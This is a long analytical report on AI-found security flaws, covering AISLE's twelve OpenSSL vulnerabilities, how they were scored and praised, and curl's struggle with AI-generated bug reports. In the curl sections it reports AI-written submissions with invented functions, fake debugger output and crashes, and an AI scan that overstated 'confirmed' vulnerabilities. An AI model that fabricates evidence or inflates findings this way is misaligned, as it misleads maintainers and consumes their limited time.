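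A CVSS base score is calculated from a fixed set of factors: whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack is complicated, whether it requires an account or some action by a user, and how much damage it does if it succeeds. CISA and Red Hat gave CVE-2025-15467 the worst possible rating on all of these. The number of programs that use the faulty function doesn't affect the base score, but it was probably one of OpenSSL's main reasons for rating the vulnerability only High.

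In March, CISA changed one answer to say that a user has to do something for the attack to work, and the score fell to 8.8, which is High on the CVSS scale too. MITRE's record includes the new score but no reason for the change. CISA lowered the score even though it noted in the same update that demonstration code for an attack was public.

Either answer can be right, depending on the program. Someone who receives a malicious encrypted e-mail may have to open it to trigger the flaw. But a login server can process a message without anyone opening it, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467*, the company's public page on the flaw, lists Kerberos, a login system for networks, as affected when it runs with a particular plugin. One score has to cover both cases. OpenSSL makes much the same complaint about CVSS in general.

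Red Hat's handling supports OpenSSL's rating. Despite the score of 9.8, Red Hat classified the flaw as Important, the second-highest of its four levels, and pointed out that it builds OpenSSL with protections that make it harder for an attacker to run code. Like Red Hat, OpenSSL looked beyond the scoring formula and chose its second-highest level. The high score is still useful to anyone who runs a program that decrypts messages from strangers, because the worst case is relevant to them.

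### What the first advisory missed

In January OpenSSL described the flaw as affecting AuthEnvelopedData, the CMS container for encrypted content with built-in protection against tampering. On 10 February Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix, a German embedded Linux company, reported that the flaw also affected EnvelopedData, the older container for encrypted content.

OpenSSL took 15 days to publish the correction. *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mráz, 2026) credited Lübbe and added EnvelopedData to the title and description, but left the severity unchanged. OpenSSL has not said how Lübbe noticed the omission.

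Users who had installed the January update were already safe. The upgrade versions in the corrected advisory are unchanged, and MITRE's record, which OpenSSL updated on the day of the correction, still cites only the January changes. *CVE-2025-15467*, Debian Linux's tracking page for the flaw, also combines the new description with the old fixes.

No second fix was necessary because Ustinov's patch added the missing check to a general function that reads the settings of AEAD ciphers, outside the code for any particular type of message. The check therefore protected both containers. Ustinov's test suggests that nobody at OpenSSL had thought about the second one. The test's sample message is AuthEnvelopedData, the type named in the advisory, and the patch contains no equivalent test for EnvelopedData.

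The mistake could still have hurt people who relied on the description instead of updating. OpenSSL recommends reading its advisories before updating, because they explain which programs are affected. For 29 days, someone whose program handled only EnvelopedData could have read this advisory and reasonably decided that the update could wait. At least one scanner, created on 28 January and listed by CVEfeed, is described by its developer as checking for overlong IVs in AuthEnvelopedData. On that description, it would have let a malicious EnvelopedData message through. No source reports that anyone was attacked as a result.

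Fort's report is private, so it isn't possible to tell whether the omission began with AISLE or with OpenSSL. AISLE's article names AuthEnvelopedData in a heading but describes an attack with EnvelopedData in the text. The article's date is unknown, so AISLE may have understood the wider problem from the start or may have written that passage after Lübbe's report. JFrog's article is dated 28 January and lists a function for decrypting EnvelopedData as vulnerable, but Ouzan promised to update the article, so the function may have been added later.

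Wherever it began, several groups had a chance to notice it. Fort said in January that AISLE's research team had validated all twelve findings. OpenSSL's maintainers then triaged the report, wrote the fix and reviewed it. Red Hat had the advisory text by 16 January, and its entry repeats the description that mentions only AuthEnvelopedData. The vulnerability databases copied the same wording on release day. All these entries agreed, but only because they all used OpenSSL's text.

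Part of the explanation may be that confirming a flaw is much easier than establishing its full extent. One message that crashes the library proves the flaw is real. Establishing its extent requires tracing every route an attacker's data can take to the faulty code, and no single test shows that the list of routes is complete. The maintainers also had little reason to keep looking once they had a fix that worked for every route.

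AISLE and JFrog still disagree about whether the flaw affects OpenSSL's older functions for decrypting PKCS#7, the format that CMS grew out of. AISLE says that these functions never reach the faulty code, but JFrog lists one of them among the cases it observed to be vulnerable. OpenSSL's corrected advisory warns about programs that process "untrusted CMS or PKCS#7 content" but doesn't name the functions concerned. The disagreement doesn't matter to anyone who has installed the January update, but it does matter to a developer trying to work out whether an old, unpatched product was exposed.

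## What OpenSSL's leaders said about AISLE, and how much it shows

### Two statements on AISLE's website

Tomáš Mráz and Matt Caswell praised AISLE when the January release came out. Mráz, the Foundation's chief technology officer, called independent research one of the most important sources of OpenSSL's security. He said that AISLE had disclosed all twelve issues. He added that the project appreciated "the high quality of the reports" and how constructively AISLE had worked with it during the repairs. Caswell, the executive director, said that secure cryptography depends on close coordination between maintainers and researchers, and thanked AISLE for its responsible disclosures and "the quality of their engagement".

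Both statements appear in AISLE's blog post about the release. The company's press release, AISLE (2026), includes only Mráz's, in slightly different words. For example, it has "these reports" instead of "the reports", and the parts of the first sentence are in a different order. The meaning is the same, but unless Mráz supplied both versions, somebody edited at least one of them.

OpenSSL does not seem to have published either statement itself. In its advisory, it names the people who reported and fixed each flaw but doesn't praise anyone. In a series of blog posts from early 2026, it covers the changes in version 4.0 without mentioning AISLE. The statements are still almost certainly genuine, because AISLE attributed them by name to two people who could easily have objected, and both have since given the company more quotes for its customer story.

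Both men praised AISLE for writing good reports, disclosing flaws responsibly and helping with the repairs, all things any good reporter does. Neither mentioned AI, compared AISLE with other reporters or said how many of its reports had been wrong. So the statements are an endorsement of one company's conduct in one set of cases, and a much weaker endorsement of AI-generated reports in general.

Press coverage relied mostly on AISLE's account, so it made the praise better known without adding independent evidence for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) quotes both statements as they appear on AISLE's blog and includes no separate comment from OpenSSL. It also repeats AISLE's view that even one accepted vulnerability in OpenSSL is rare, but presents it as general opinion. TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem*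 quotes Mráz's praise in its headline. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* says AISLE issued fixes for all twelve flaws, but OpenSSL credits AISLE's staff with only five fixes.

### What "high quality" probably meant

AISLE says that its reports included complete steps for reproducing each problem, an analysis of the root cause and a proposed patch. These save the maintainers work, because they can use the steps to confirm that the flaw is real, the analysis to find the code to change, and the patch as a starting point for the fix.

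CVE-2025-69419 shows how much work a root cause analysis can save. When OpenSSL read a name from a PKCS#12 file, it converted the text to another encoding, in which some two-byte characters take three bytes. A helper function mistakenly used the number of bytes left to read as the amount of space left to write. If two bytes were left, a three-byte character appeared not to fit, so the function returned −1 to signal an error. The calling code added the −1 to the length of the text without checking for an error. The length could then become negative, which made the library write the final zero byte before the start of the buffer.

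A maintainer who received only a file that caused a crash would have to work all of that out from the file, which takes much longer than checking somebody else's explanation. But the explanation above comes from OpenSSL's advisory, and AISLE's reports are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of it AISLE supplied.

Human review probably also contributed to the quality of the reports. AISLE says its researchers validated all twelve findings, so Mráz was praising the combined work of an AI system and the people who operate it. His praise doesn't show how good the system's reports would have been without those people.

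Good reporters also answer questions and keep working on the problem after they report it. OpenSSL's advisory confirms one example, the follow-up report about CVE-2025-11187. The rest of the evidence is what AISLE, Mráz and Caswell say about the collaboration.

| Claim | Public support |
|---|---|
| AISLE reported all twelve flaws | OpenSSL's advisory |
| AISLE's staff developed or helped develop five fixes | OpenSSL's advisory |
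| AISLE followed up on at least one report | OpenSSL's advisory |
| The reports were good and AISLE was helpful during the repairs | Mráz and Caswell, in statements published by AISLE |
| The reports included reproduction steps, a root cause and a proposed patch | AISLE only |
| An AI system discovered all twelve flaws | AISLE only |
| AISLE's research team validated all twelve findings | AISLE only |

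Even excellent reports make work for maintainers. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026), Fort warns that if AI systems find many more flaws without more people able to handle them, this may lead to burnout rather than better security.

### Supporter, user and customer

The OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters* page lists AISLE among the organisations that provide in-kind support (goods or services instead of money). AISLE provides access to its analyzer, which maintainers can tag on pull requests. Other companies have similar arrangements. Black Duck, another security company, provides the code-scanning service Coverity, and IBM provides machines for testing.

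OpenSSL's *Sponsorship Policy*, which still refers to the old Management Committee, lists free products and in-kind arrangements as forms of sponsorship, so it covers such gifts. Mráz and Caswell are therefore senior figures in an organisation that AISLE sponsors, and Mráz also sits on its board.

AISLE calls the Foundation a customer, but the Foundation probably doesn't pay for the analyzer. AISLE offers it free to eligible open-source projects, such as those that other software depends on. OpenSSL clearly qualifies, and it might not be able to afford the analyzer otherwise. The web page that describes this offer also features Mráz's January statement, which gives AISLE publicity that would be hard to buy.

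Praise is weaker evidence when the person giving it already depends on the company's free product, so the order of events matters. According to AISLE's customer story, the Foundation adopted the analyzer after the January release. The supporters page gives no date for AISLE's listing. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort mentions both the listing and the use of the analyzer on pull requests. That post was online by 18 February, when the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted it in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, so both arrangements existed within about three weeks of the release.

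So the praise probably came first, though not by much. The two sides may already have been discussing the analyzer on 27 January, and AISLE had been reporting problems in unreleased OpenSSL code during 2025. Mráz and Caswell also had an ordinary reason to be gracious, since OpenSSL depends on private reports and benefits from thanking the people who send them. And AISLE chose which comments to publish, so it probably would have left out a lukewarm one.

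The later praise is weaker evidence, because by then Caswell and Mráz were both using AISLE's product and helping to advertise it. In the customer story, Caswell says that AISLE has increased the Foundation's confidence in the code it ships, and Mráz compares the system to "a very fast colleague". AISLE itself, not Caswell or Mráz, says in the story that its system "stood above the rest" during a wave of AI-generated reports. AISLE also claims there that OpenSSL now fixes problems faster, but gives no figures.

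The maintainers' use of the analyzer is better evidence than their statements in a customer story, because they use it in public. Fort describes how Mráz asked the analyzer to review a pull request that added a new cipher to OpenSSL. It identified six potential issues, including a missing size check that could have let the library write past the end of a buffer. One member of the OpenSSL team replied, "I'm impressed by this catch!" Another thought the same pattern was worth extending to similar ciphers elsewhere in the library. Fort doesn't say how many of the six issues were real.

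The maintainers evaluate the analyzer's suggestions rather than simply accepting them. In a screenshot in the customer story, a developer calls one recommendation valid but considers an alternative. The maintainers would treat a human reviewer's suggestion in roughly the same way. They also seem to find the tool useful, since they keep tagging it when they could stop.

The conflict of interest has little bearing on whether the twelve flaws AISLE found were real, because the evidence doesn't depend on what Mráz and Caswell said. OpenSSL had reason to be strict about granting CVEs, the patches are public, and outsiders have examined the most serious flaw closely enough to exploit it.

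Their statements matter more as evidence of what AISLE was like to deal with, which the CVEs don't show. Mráz and Caswell were in a position to know, and almost nobody outside OpenSSL and AISLE was. The best witnesses also have a relationship with the company, which is unfortunate but no reason to ignore what they said.

### How many reports did OpenSSL reject?

Neither OpenSSL nor AISLE appears to have published how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because false reports had worn out curl's maintainers.

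According to a summary of their conference talk, *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, Krivka and Vlcek (2026) claimed that AISLE's system found and verified more than 500 vulnerabilities in six months, 133 of which received CVEs, with a false positive rate below 5%. These figures cover all the projects AISLE examined, and the summary gives no separate figure for OpenSSL.

By the end of January, AISLE had 15 OpenSSL CVEs and, by its own count, six more findings that OpenSSL fixed before release. If the same 5% rate applied to OpenSSL, AISLE would have sent about one false report alongside those 21 accepted findings, which would have given the maintainers very little to complain about.

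But it isn't clear what the 5% measures. It could be the share of submitted reports that maintainers rejected, which would be strong evidence about how much of a burden the reports were. Or it could be the share of the system's findings that AISLE's own staff rejected before submission, which would be more useful for judging the AI system and wouldn't show how maintainers judged the reports they received.

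A low false positive rate also doesn't rule out other kinds of unproductive report. A bug can be real without being a security problem, or somebody else may have already reported it. Only about a quarter of AISLE's 500 findings had CVEs, partly because some projects don't assign them. Some findings may also still have been waiting for one.

Another company's experience suggests that OpenSSL may not assign a CVE to every memory error reported to it. In October 2025 a commenter called "lc" replied to *AISLE discovered three new OpenSSL vulnerabilities* (Kulveit, 2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The commenter's company had reported several similar memory errors to OpenSSL in the previous month, using its own scanner, but lc wasn't sure whether any had received a CVE. The commenter warned that AI security startups often credit an AI with findings that took a lot of human effort.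 This is a competitor's opinion, but lc also called OpenSSL "a very hardened target" and said that any security bug found there was impressive.

The maintainers' behaviour is some evidence that AISLE's rejection rate was low. If they had spent the autumn dismissing false reports from AISLE, they would have been unlikely to praise the reports' quality in January and then invite the same system to comment on their pull requests. The rate could still fall within a wide range, because a team might be happy with a reporter who was wrong a fifth of the time if the other reports were good enough and the wrong ones were easy to check.

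OpenSSL has the data to settle this. Its 2026 conference programme included a talk by Norbert Pócs (2026) on security report statistics, *Re urgent eight critical 0 day vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, whose title looks like a joke about the e-mails the team receives. In *The security response process of the OpenSSL Library*, scheduled for the day before, Mráz (2026) was due to discuss the impact of AI-generated reports. Neither abstract includes figures.

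### Ten of the twelve flaws were Low

Some of the ten Low-severity flaws were very unlikely to hurt anyone. CVE-2025-68160 was in a feature that OpenSSL's own command-line programs typically use only on VMS, an old operating system. CVE-2025-69420 affected programs that verify responses in a timestamp protocol that OpenSSL says is not widely used. CVE-2026-22795 let an attacker make the library read from the wrong place in memory, but only from the first 256 addresses. Most modern operating systems leave that area empty, so the read reliably crashes the program and does nothing worse.

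This is a good objection to measuring how much safer OpenSSL became by the total of twelve flaws. One High flaw probably mattered more to users than all ten Low ones together. AISLE's blog post lists the severity of each flaw, but its headline is about the total.

The flaws' low severity is a weaker objection to the praise. Severity measures how dangerous a flaw is to users, and a report about a minor flaw can still be clear and correct. The Low flaws also had to meet OpenSSL's standard for a CVE. But a large number of good reports about minor flaws helps the maintainers while also giving them more work.

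In a broader objection under Schneier's post, a reader called Celos argued that security depends on the vulnerabilities that remain, because an attacker needs only one. Some did remain after the January release. OpenSSL fixed seven more in April, five of which Fort counts as AISLE's discoveries. But fixing some flaws is better than fixing none, and nobody at OpenSSL had claimed that AISLE had found them all.

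### Why none of the twelve affected BoringSSL

AISLE describes OpenSSL as one of the most scrutinised pieces of software in the world, which makes finding twelve flaws there sound extraordinary. Online commenters replied that none of the twelve affects BoringSSL, a separate library that Google developed from a copy of OpenSSL's code. If so, they suggested, OpenSSL may have been an easier target than its reputation implies.

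The commenters were right about the facts. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) marks each of the twelve January flaws "Not affected". Its developers say that eight of them entered OpenSSL after Google made its copy. The other four were in code that the developers removed at the start. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) for the June flaws was again headed "BoringSSL Not Affected".

(One of these entries conflicts with AISLE's account. Fort traces CVE-2026-22796 to OpenSSL's predecessor, SSLeay, but BoringSSL's developers put it among the flaws introduced after the copy. Both can't be right. BoringSSL is safe either way, because it removed the whole module.)

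BoringSSL escaped mostly because it has less code. It dropped OpenSSL's modules for CMS, PKCS#7 and timestamps, along with support for VMS, and has its own minimal code for PKCS#12 files. Four of the January flaws were in OpenSSL's handling of PKCS#12. Only two, CVE-2025-66199 and CVE-2025-15468, were in the code for secure network connections, which is what most people use OpenSSL for.

That weakens AISLE's description of the target. Experts have scrutinized OpenSSL for decades, but they may not have examined every rarely used feature with equal care. Four of the twelve flaws were also at most a few years old, because they are absent from version 3.0, which came out in 2021.

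CVE-2025-66199 allows the fairest comparison between the two libraries, because both support compressed certificates and BoringSSL's developers wrote their own version. BoringSSL avoided the flaw because its code correctly checks the uncompressed length, not because it has less code. OpenSSL allocated memory without first checking that length against the configured limit.

The flaws are still real for the many people whose systems include OpenSSL, even though a different library left out the faulty code. AISLE has also found flaws in other software. By February, Fort was claiming more than 100 CVEs in over 30 projects, including GnuTLS, another library for secure connections.

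AISLE's findings were also useful to BoringSSL. In several of the January flaws, OpenSSL had failed to check the type of a value in a data structure called ASN1_TYPE. BoringSSL uses the same structure, so its developers audited every place where their library reads it. They found no such mistakes, but they evidently thought the reports justified the audit.

### What Schneier and Stenberg made of it

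Schneier responded enthusiastically in the February post, agreeing with Fort's title, *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, quoting three paragraphs about the OpenSSL results, and adding that AI was changing cybersecurity "faster than expected". Schneier also warned that attackers would use the same capability. The post has no independent analysis of the twelve flaws. In April, Fort cited Schneier's reaction in AISLE's next announcement. Readers could easily have mistaken it for a separate assessment, but it was based on AISLE's own summary.

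At the end of June, four months after the post, Schneier talked with Jaya Baloo, one of AISLE's founders, at a meetup in Prague that AISLE co-hosted (Bouček, 2026, *Bruce Schneier*). There is no sign of an earlier connection.

Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and had just announced the end of its bug bounty, had more direct experience. In a LinkedIn post that Fort quotes, Stenberg said he was "a little amazed" by the number of OpenSSL CVEs and called them an example of what AI can do for open-source security "when used for good". He hadn't handled the OpenSSL reports and couldn't vouch for them individually, but AISLE had also been reporting flaws to curl, so he had received the company's reports as well as the worthless ones.

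## curl: false AI reports in 2025 and what followed

curl is a free command-line program that transfers data to and from internet addresses. Its library, libcurl, lets other programs do the same, and manufacturers build it into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, has led curl almost from the start. In November 1996 he found a download tool of about 100 lines that Rafael Sagula, a Brazilian student, had just put online. He wanted to use it to fetch currency rates for a chat room. He began sending Sagula improvements and soon took over the project. By January 2026 he had written 53% of all changes in curl's repository, according to *My first 20,000 curl commits* (Stenberg, 2026). No company or foundation owns the project. In 2025 its security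 team had seven members, and only Stenberg worked on curl full time.

Like OpenSSL, curl assigns its own CVEs, rates flaws on four levels (with "Medium" where OpenSSL has "Moderate") and does not use CVSS. Unlike OpenSSL's reporters, curl's could earn money through a bug bounty, which the project started in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website where outsiders report flaws to organisations. Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that a separate programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards for many years.

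### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

On 4 May 2025, a user called evilginx reported a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two data streams in one connection depend on each other. This would crash curl or possibly let an attacker run code. The report rated the flaw's severity as High.

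The report looked thorough. It included instructions for setting up a test server, a program that acted as the malicious server, output from a debugger (a tool that shows what a program was doing when it failed), and advice on how to detect the attack. According to AISLE, its OpenSSL reports had much the same parts, so a maintainer could not have told a good report from a bad one by those parts alone.

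According to the debugger output, the crash happened in a function called "ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame". The New Stack quotes Stenberg's reply, "There is no function named like this". In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk in October 2026, Stenberg (2026) says that somebody, or some AI system, had made up the function, the debugger session, the crash and the memory contents shown as evidence.

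### Why it took so long to disprove

Searching curl's code for a function name takes seconds, but here it would not have settled much. curl can use a separate library, ngtcp2, for HTTP/3, so a maintainer who found nothing in curl's own code would have had to search ngtcp2 too. A reporter can also get a name wrong and still have found a real crash.

The next step was to try the demonstration. According to *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities* (2025), the reporter's patch for the test server did not apply, and the reporter's answers to the team's questions read like responses to a prompt. A patch can fail for innocent reasons, such as a different software version, so someone has to rule those out before accusing the reporter of lying.

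The sender did not have to do such work, because an AI system can write debugger output without running a debugger. Stenberg told The New Stack about another reporter who had left the prompt in the report, including its final request, "and make it sound alarming". Five days after the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* wrote that the real issue was the small effort of submitting a report compared with the large effort of dismissing one, not AI.

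curl's bounty had long attracted bad reports. When Stenberg reviewed its first five and a half years, he found that nearly two thirds of the reports described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. The team usually dismissed those in a few minutes. He worried more about what he called "good crap", long and well-written reports that took real analysis to refute. Before AI, there were fewer of these because writing one usually required some knowledge of the code.

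In a later talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg said he had been inexperienced and had wasted far too much time on the HTTP/3 report (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Maintainers do get quicker at judging reports, but they cannot get much quicker without sometimes dismissing a real flaw, which in curl would be present in billions of devices.

### How many reports were valid

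In April 2025, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports since the bounty began (*Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*). The May figures come from his weekly e-mail, and the July figures from *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). "Valid" here means that curl's security team confirmed a vulnerability.

| Period | Reports | Valid | Marked as AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | No figure |
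| April 2019 to April 2025 | 520 | 78 (15%) | 11 (2%) |
| January to 9 May 2025 | 32 | 2 (6%) | 6 (19%) |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | About 20% |

At FOSDEM in February 2026, Stenberg described the same decline as a fall from one valid report in six to one in 20 or 30.

AI slop accounts for only part of this. Of the 32 reports up to 9 May, 10 described ordinary bugs, which curl fixed, and 14 were neither valid nor obviously slop. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those 14 reporters too, and that they had hidden their use of it better. He may well be right, but nobody can check, so the 20% is better read as a minimum.

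Real flaws also seem to have become scarcer. At two reports a week, curl would have received about 54 by early July. If 5% were valid, that is about three in six months, compared with roughly one a month before. Stenberg suggested that researchers had found the easy flaws during the bounty's first five years. With such small numbers, two or three more valid reports would have changed the percentage a lot.

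### What a valid report cost in hours

curl does not record how long its team spends on reports. In July 2025, however, Stenberg wrote that each one occupied three or four people, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for as long as one to three hours. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many hours of reviewing it took to arrive at one valid report.

The low estimate assumes that three people spend half an hour each on a report, or 1.5 hours in total. The high estimate assumes four people spend three hours each, or 12 hours. The middle estimate, 3.5 hours, assumes an average of three and a half people spend one hour each, which is a guess between Stenberg's figures for time per person. All three estimates assume that valid and invalid reports take equally long, and they exclude time spent on fixes.

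| Valid reports | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 6 | 9 hours | 21 hours | 72 hours |
| One in 20 | 30 hours | 70 hours | 240 hours |
| One in 30 | 45 hours | 105 hours | 360 hours |

The estimates in the high column are almost certainly too high, because Stenberg gave three hours as an occasional extreme. Those in the first row are probably too high as well, because the team used to dismiss many bad reports within minutes. If so, the real increase was larger than the table shows. Some of the hours also led to fixes for ordinary bugs.

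Stenberg wrote that eight reports had arrived in the week before his July post. At 3.5 hours each, they would take 28 hours, or four hours for each of the team's seven members. He thought his colleagues might each have only three hours a week for all their work on curl.

### Declarations, bans and public shaming

After the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg added a question to the submission form requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI. He said at FOSDEM that it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They may have stopped because only those who answered "yes" were asked extra questions.

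He also banned people who sent slop, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a member's reputation when a project rejects a report, but this bothers only people who have a reputation to protect.

Public shaming worked a little better. Stenberg kept a public list of slop reports, which had 21 entries by mid-July 2025, and told the FOSDEM audience that shaming had worked to some degree. But the reports continued, and many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, which limits how much shame they feel.

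If curl had refused all AI-assisted reports, it would have lost some very good ones. In one week of September 2025, it received two slop reports whose demonstration code did not use curl, and several accurate, detailed reports, mostly from the researcher Joshua Rogers (Stenberg, 2025, *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*). Rogers had worked mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. curl merged about 50 fixes from his first list of more than 200 possible problems. By then, AISLE was also sending curl useful findings.

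Several people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report and refund it if the report was good. Stenberg decided against it. Handling payments and refunds across many countries would have given the maintainers more work, and a fee might have kept out people with real findings.

### The end of the bounty

Stenberg proposed ending the bounty in a public pull request on 14 January 2026. He formally announced the decision on 26 January, the day before OpenSSL's release, in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws by July 2025, and it paid more than $100,000 for 87 flaws in total.

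The reason given in a new document in curl's repository was that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems in bad faith, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

curl paid $500 for a Low flaw and up to $10,000 for a Critical one. Somebody who believed that one report in 30 would earn $500 could expect about $17 per attempt, which is attractive if an attempt takes ten minutes and failure carries no penalty. The real odds for unchecked AI output were surely much worse, but a sender who overestimated them still had a reason to try. Stenberg thought the top reward also explained why so many reports were labeled "critical".

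Some of Stenberg's own evidence does not fit the argument well. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply while the others' stayed flat or fell slightly. Bounties cannot explain that difference, because all the projects paid them. At FOSDEM, someone whose project had never had a bounty said such reports had increased by 600%. Stenberg acknowledged that he did not know why curl was worse off than other projects. He had written in July that many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

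Ending the rewards also risked losing good researchers. Harry Sintonen alone reported 25 of the first 69 flaws that earned a reward. Stenberg expected the best reporters to continue without payment.

On 4 February, only a few days after the bounty ended, he posted that early data suggested the change "may not make much difference". Later that winter, he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub the same day it stopped paying, and he wondered whether the senders had not found the new address yet.

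### Back to HackerOne

The move to GitHub lasted one month. GitHub's system sent the full text of each confidential report by e-mail, and the team could not turn that off. The team also could not publish rejected reports, which curl does as a matter of principle, or label reports as slop to count them. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

The slop did not come back, which suggests that HackerOne's users had not been its main source. The team received more reports than ever, but they were good. In April Stenberg called the new situation "high-quality chaos". About twice as many reports were arriving as in 2025, and the team was confirming 15 or 16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the slop began. A larger share of the rest described real bugs. Nearly all the reporters were using AI.

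Ending the bounty probably had little to do with the improvement. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same change, and people from more than 25 said yes, including Firefox, Django and Wireshark. Not all of these projects had just cancelled a bounty. He attributed the improvement mainly to better tools, which would explain why so many projects saw it at once. Removing the money may still have discouraged some people from sending worthless reports, but the data don't show how much each factor contributed.

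Ending the bounty did not stop people from reporting real flaws. curl published nine CVEs in 2025, while it still paid bounties. By mid-November 2026 it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, nearly all of them after the payments ended.

### Too many good reports

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At 3.5 hours per report, the middle assumption, seven reports a week would take about 25 hours to review, up from seven hours in early 2025, when two arrived each week. The team now got one valid report for about every 23 hours of reviewing, compared with every 70 hours before, so its time was much better spent, but it didn't have enough time for the number of reports.

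The 3.5-hour figure is also too low for 2026. In his October slides, Stenberg put the work at hours to days per report and said that better reports take longer. The team can close a false report with no further work, but once it confirms a flaw, it has to write a fix, work out which version introduced the mistake, and publish an advisory.

Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he was worried about his colleagues. Twelve confirmed flaws, a record for curl, were pending for the next release, and by 5 June there were thirteen (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*).

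Part of the trouble was that AI systems were better at finding bugs than at judging whether a bug endangered anyone. In May, someone with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, used it to scan curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's team accepted one and rated it Low. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, though he thought AI analysers in general were far better than older tools.

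The curl maintainers took a break from 1 July to 3 August, during which they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with a paid support contract. One person e-mailed Stenberg privately anyway, and he ignored it. No emergency followed, and no company bought a contract to get around the pause. In August he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in a post on the same blog as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). It is unknown whether attackers gained anything from the delay.

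After the break, curl fixed nine vulnerabilities in its release of 2 September and 22 more on 14 October. One of the 22 was curl's first flaw rated High since 2023. It could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading data to it, although Stenberg considered a successful attack very unlikely. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. The flaw was much more serious than the one rated Low from the Mythos scan, and it makes Stenberg's verdict in May look premature.

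curl brought its release forward by two weeks because of the flaw and published the fix 29 days after the report. OpenSSL had needed 44 days for its High flaw in January.

### Reporting minor flaws in public

On 20 October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl would handle Low and Medium flaws in public from 26 October. Reporters now describe these flaws in the project's public issue tracker on GitHub, and only High and Critical flaws stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure of a flaw's severity can still ask the team on HackerOne first. In recent years the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below High. OpenSSL also relaxed its handling of Low flaws in 2026.

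Stenberg gave overload as the only reason for the change. He wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and that the project had to act "to survive". He hoped more people would share the work by questioning doubtful claims, checking fixes or helping to write advisories, though he did not claim that a public report takes less work than a private one. Researchers with AI tools were already checking each new set of fixes for gaps as soon as curl published it, and he wanted them to do this before the release.

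The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too. The change is smaller than it sounds, because curl was already merging fixes for minor flaws into its public code as soon as they were ready, and an attacker who studied those fixes could have worked out some of the flaws. Under the new rule, attackers also get a plain description of the problem, often before a fix exists. Stenberg admitted that this gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw, which puts users at more risk, and that he saw no way to avoid it.

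Someone might also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. He thought this unlikely, since reporters almost never understate their findings.

The curl team discussed ignoring Low flaws altogether as a simpler way to save time, but under the CVE Program's rules a reporter can appeal, and somebody else may then assign the CVE. The team had been through one such dispute that year, over a bug that mattered only if a user connected to a hostname starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE, which handled the appeal, contacted the team in February, May and June, and Stenberg sent much the same answer each time before MITRE agreed that no CVE was necessary.

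curl still assigns CVEs to Low-severity flaws but has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg complained that AI systems often construct sequences of options that no real program would use and then report the result as a vulnerability. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, he describes how maintainers now label each public report as under assessment, and then as Low, Medium or no vulnerability, which lets outsiders dispute the decision. Maintainers merge the fix as soon as it works and publish the CVE record with the next release, sometimes weeks later.

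By October, it made little sense to sort reports by whether they involved AI. Stenberg wrote that month in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and that all of them had involved AI to some extent. Most were accurate, though far too long. He no longer called them slop, and he objected when people told him to ignore them, because the flaws they described were real.

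The first large test of the new rule came on 5 November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl a single e-mail with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. curl had asked to join the programme. Stenberg posted the claims on GitHub one by one over several days to limit the load on the team. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all rated Low severity. Another 36 claims were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong and came with a suggested fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

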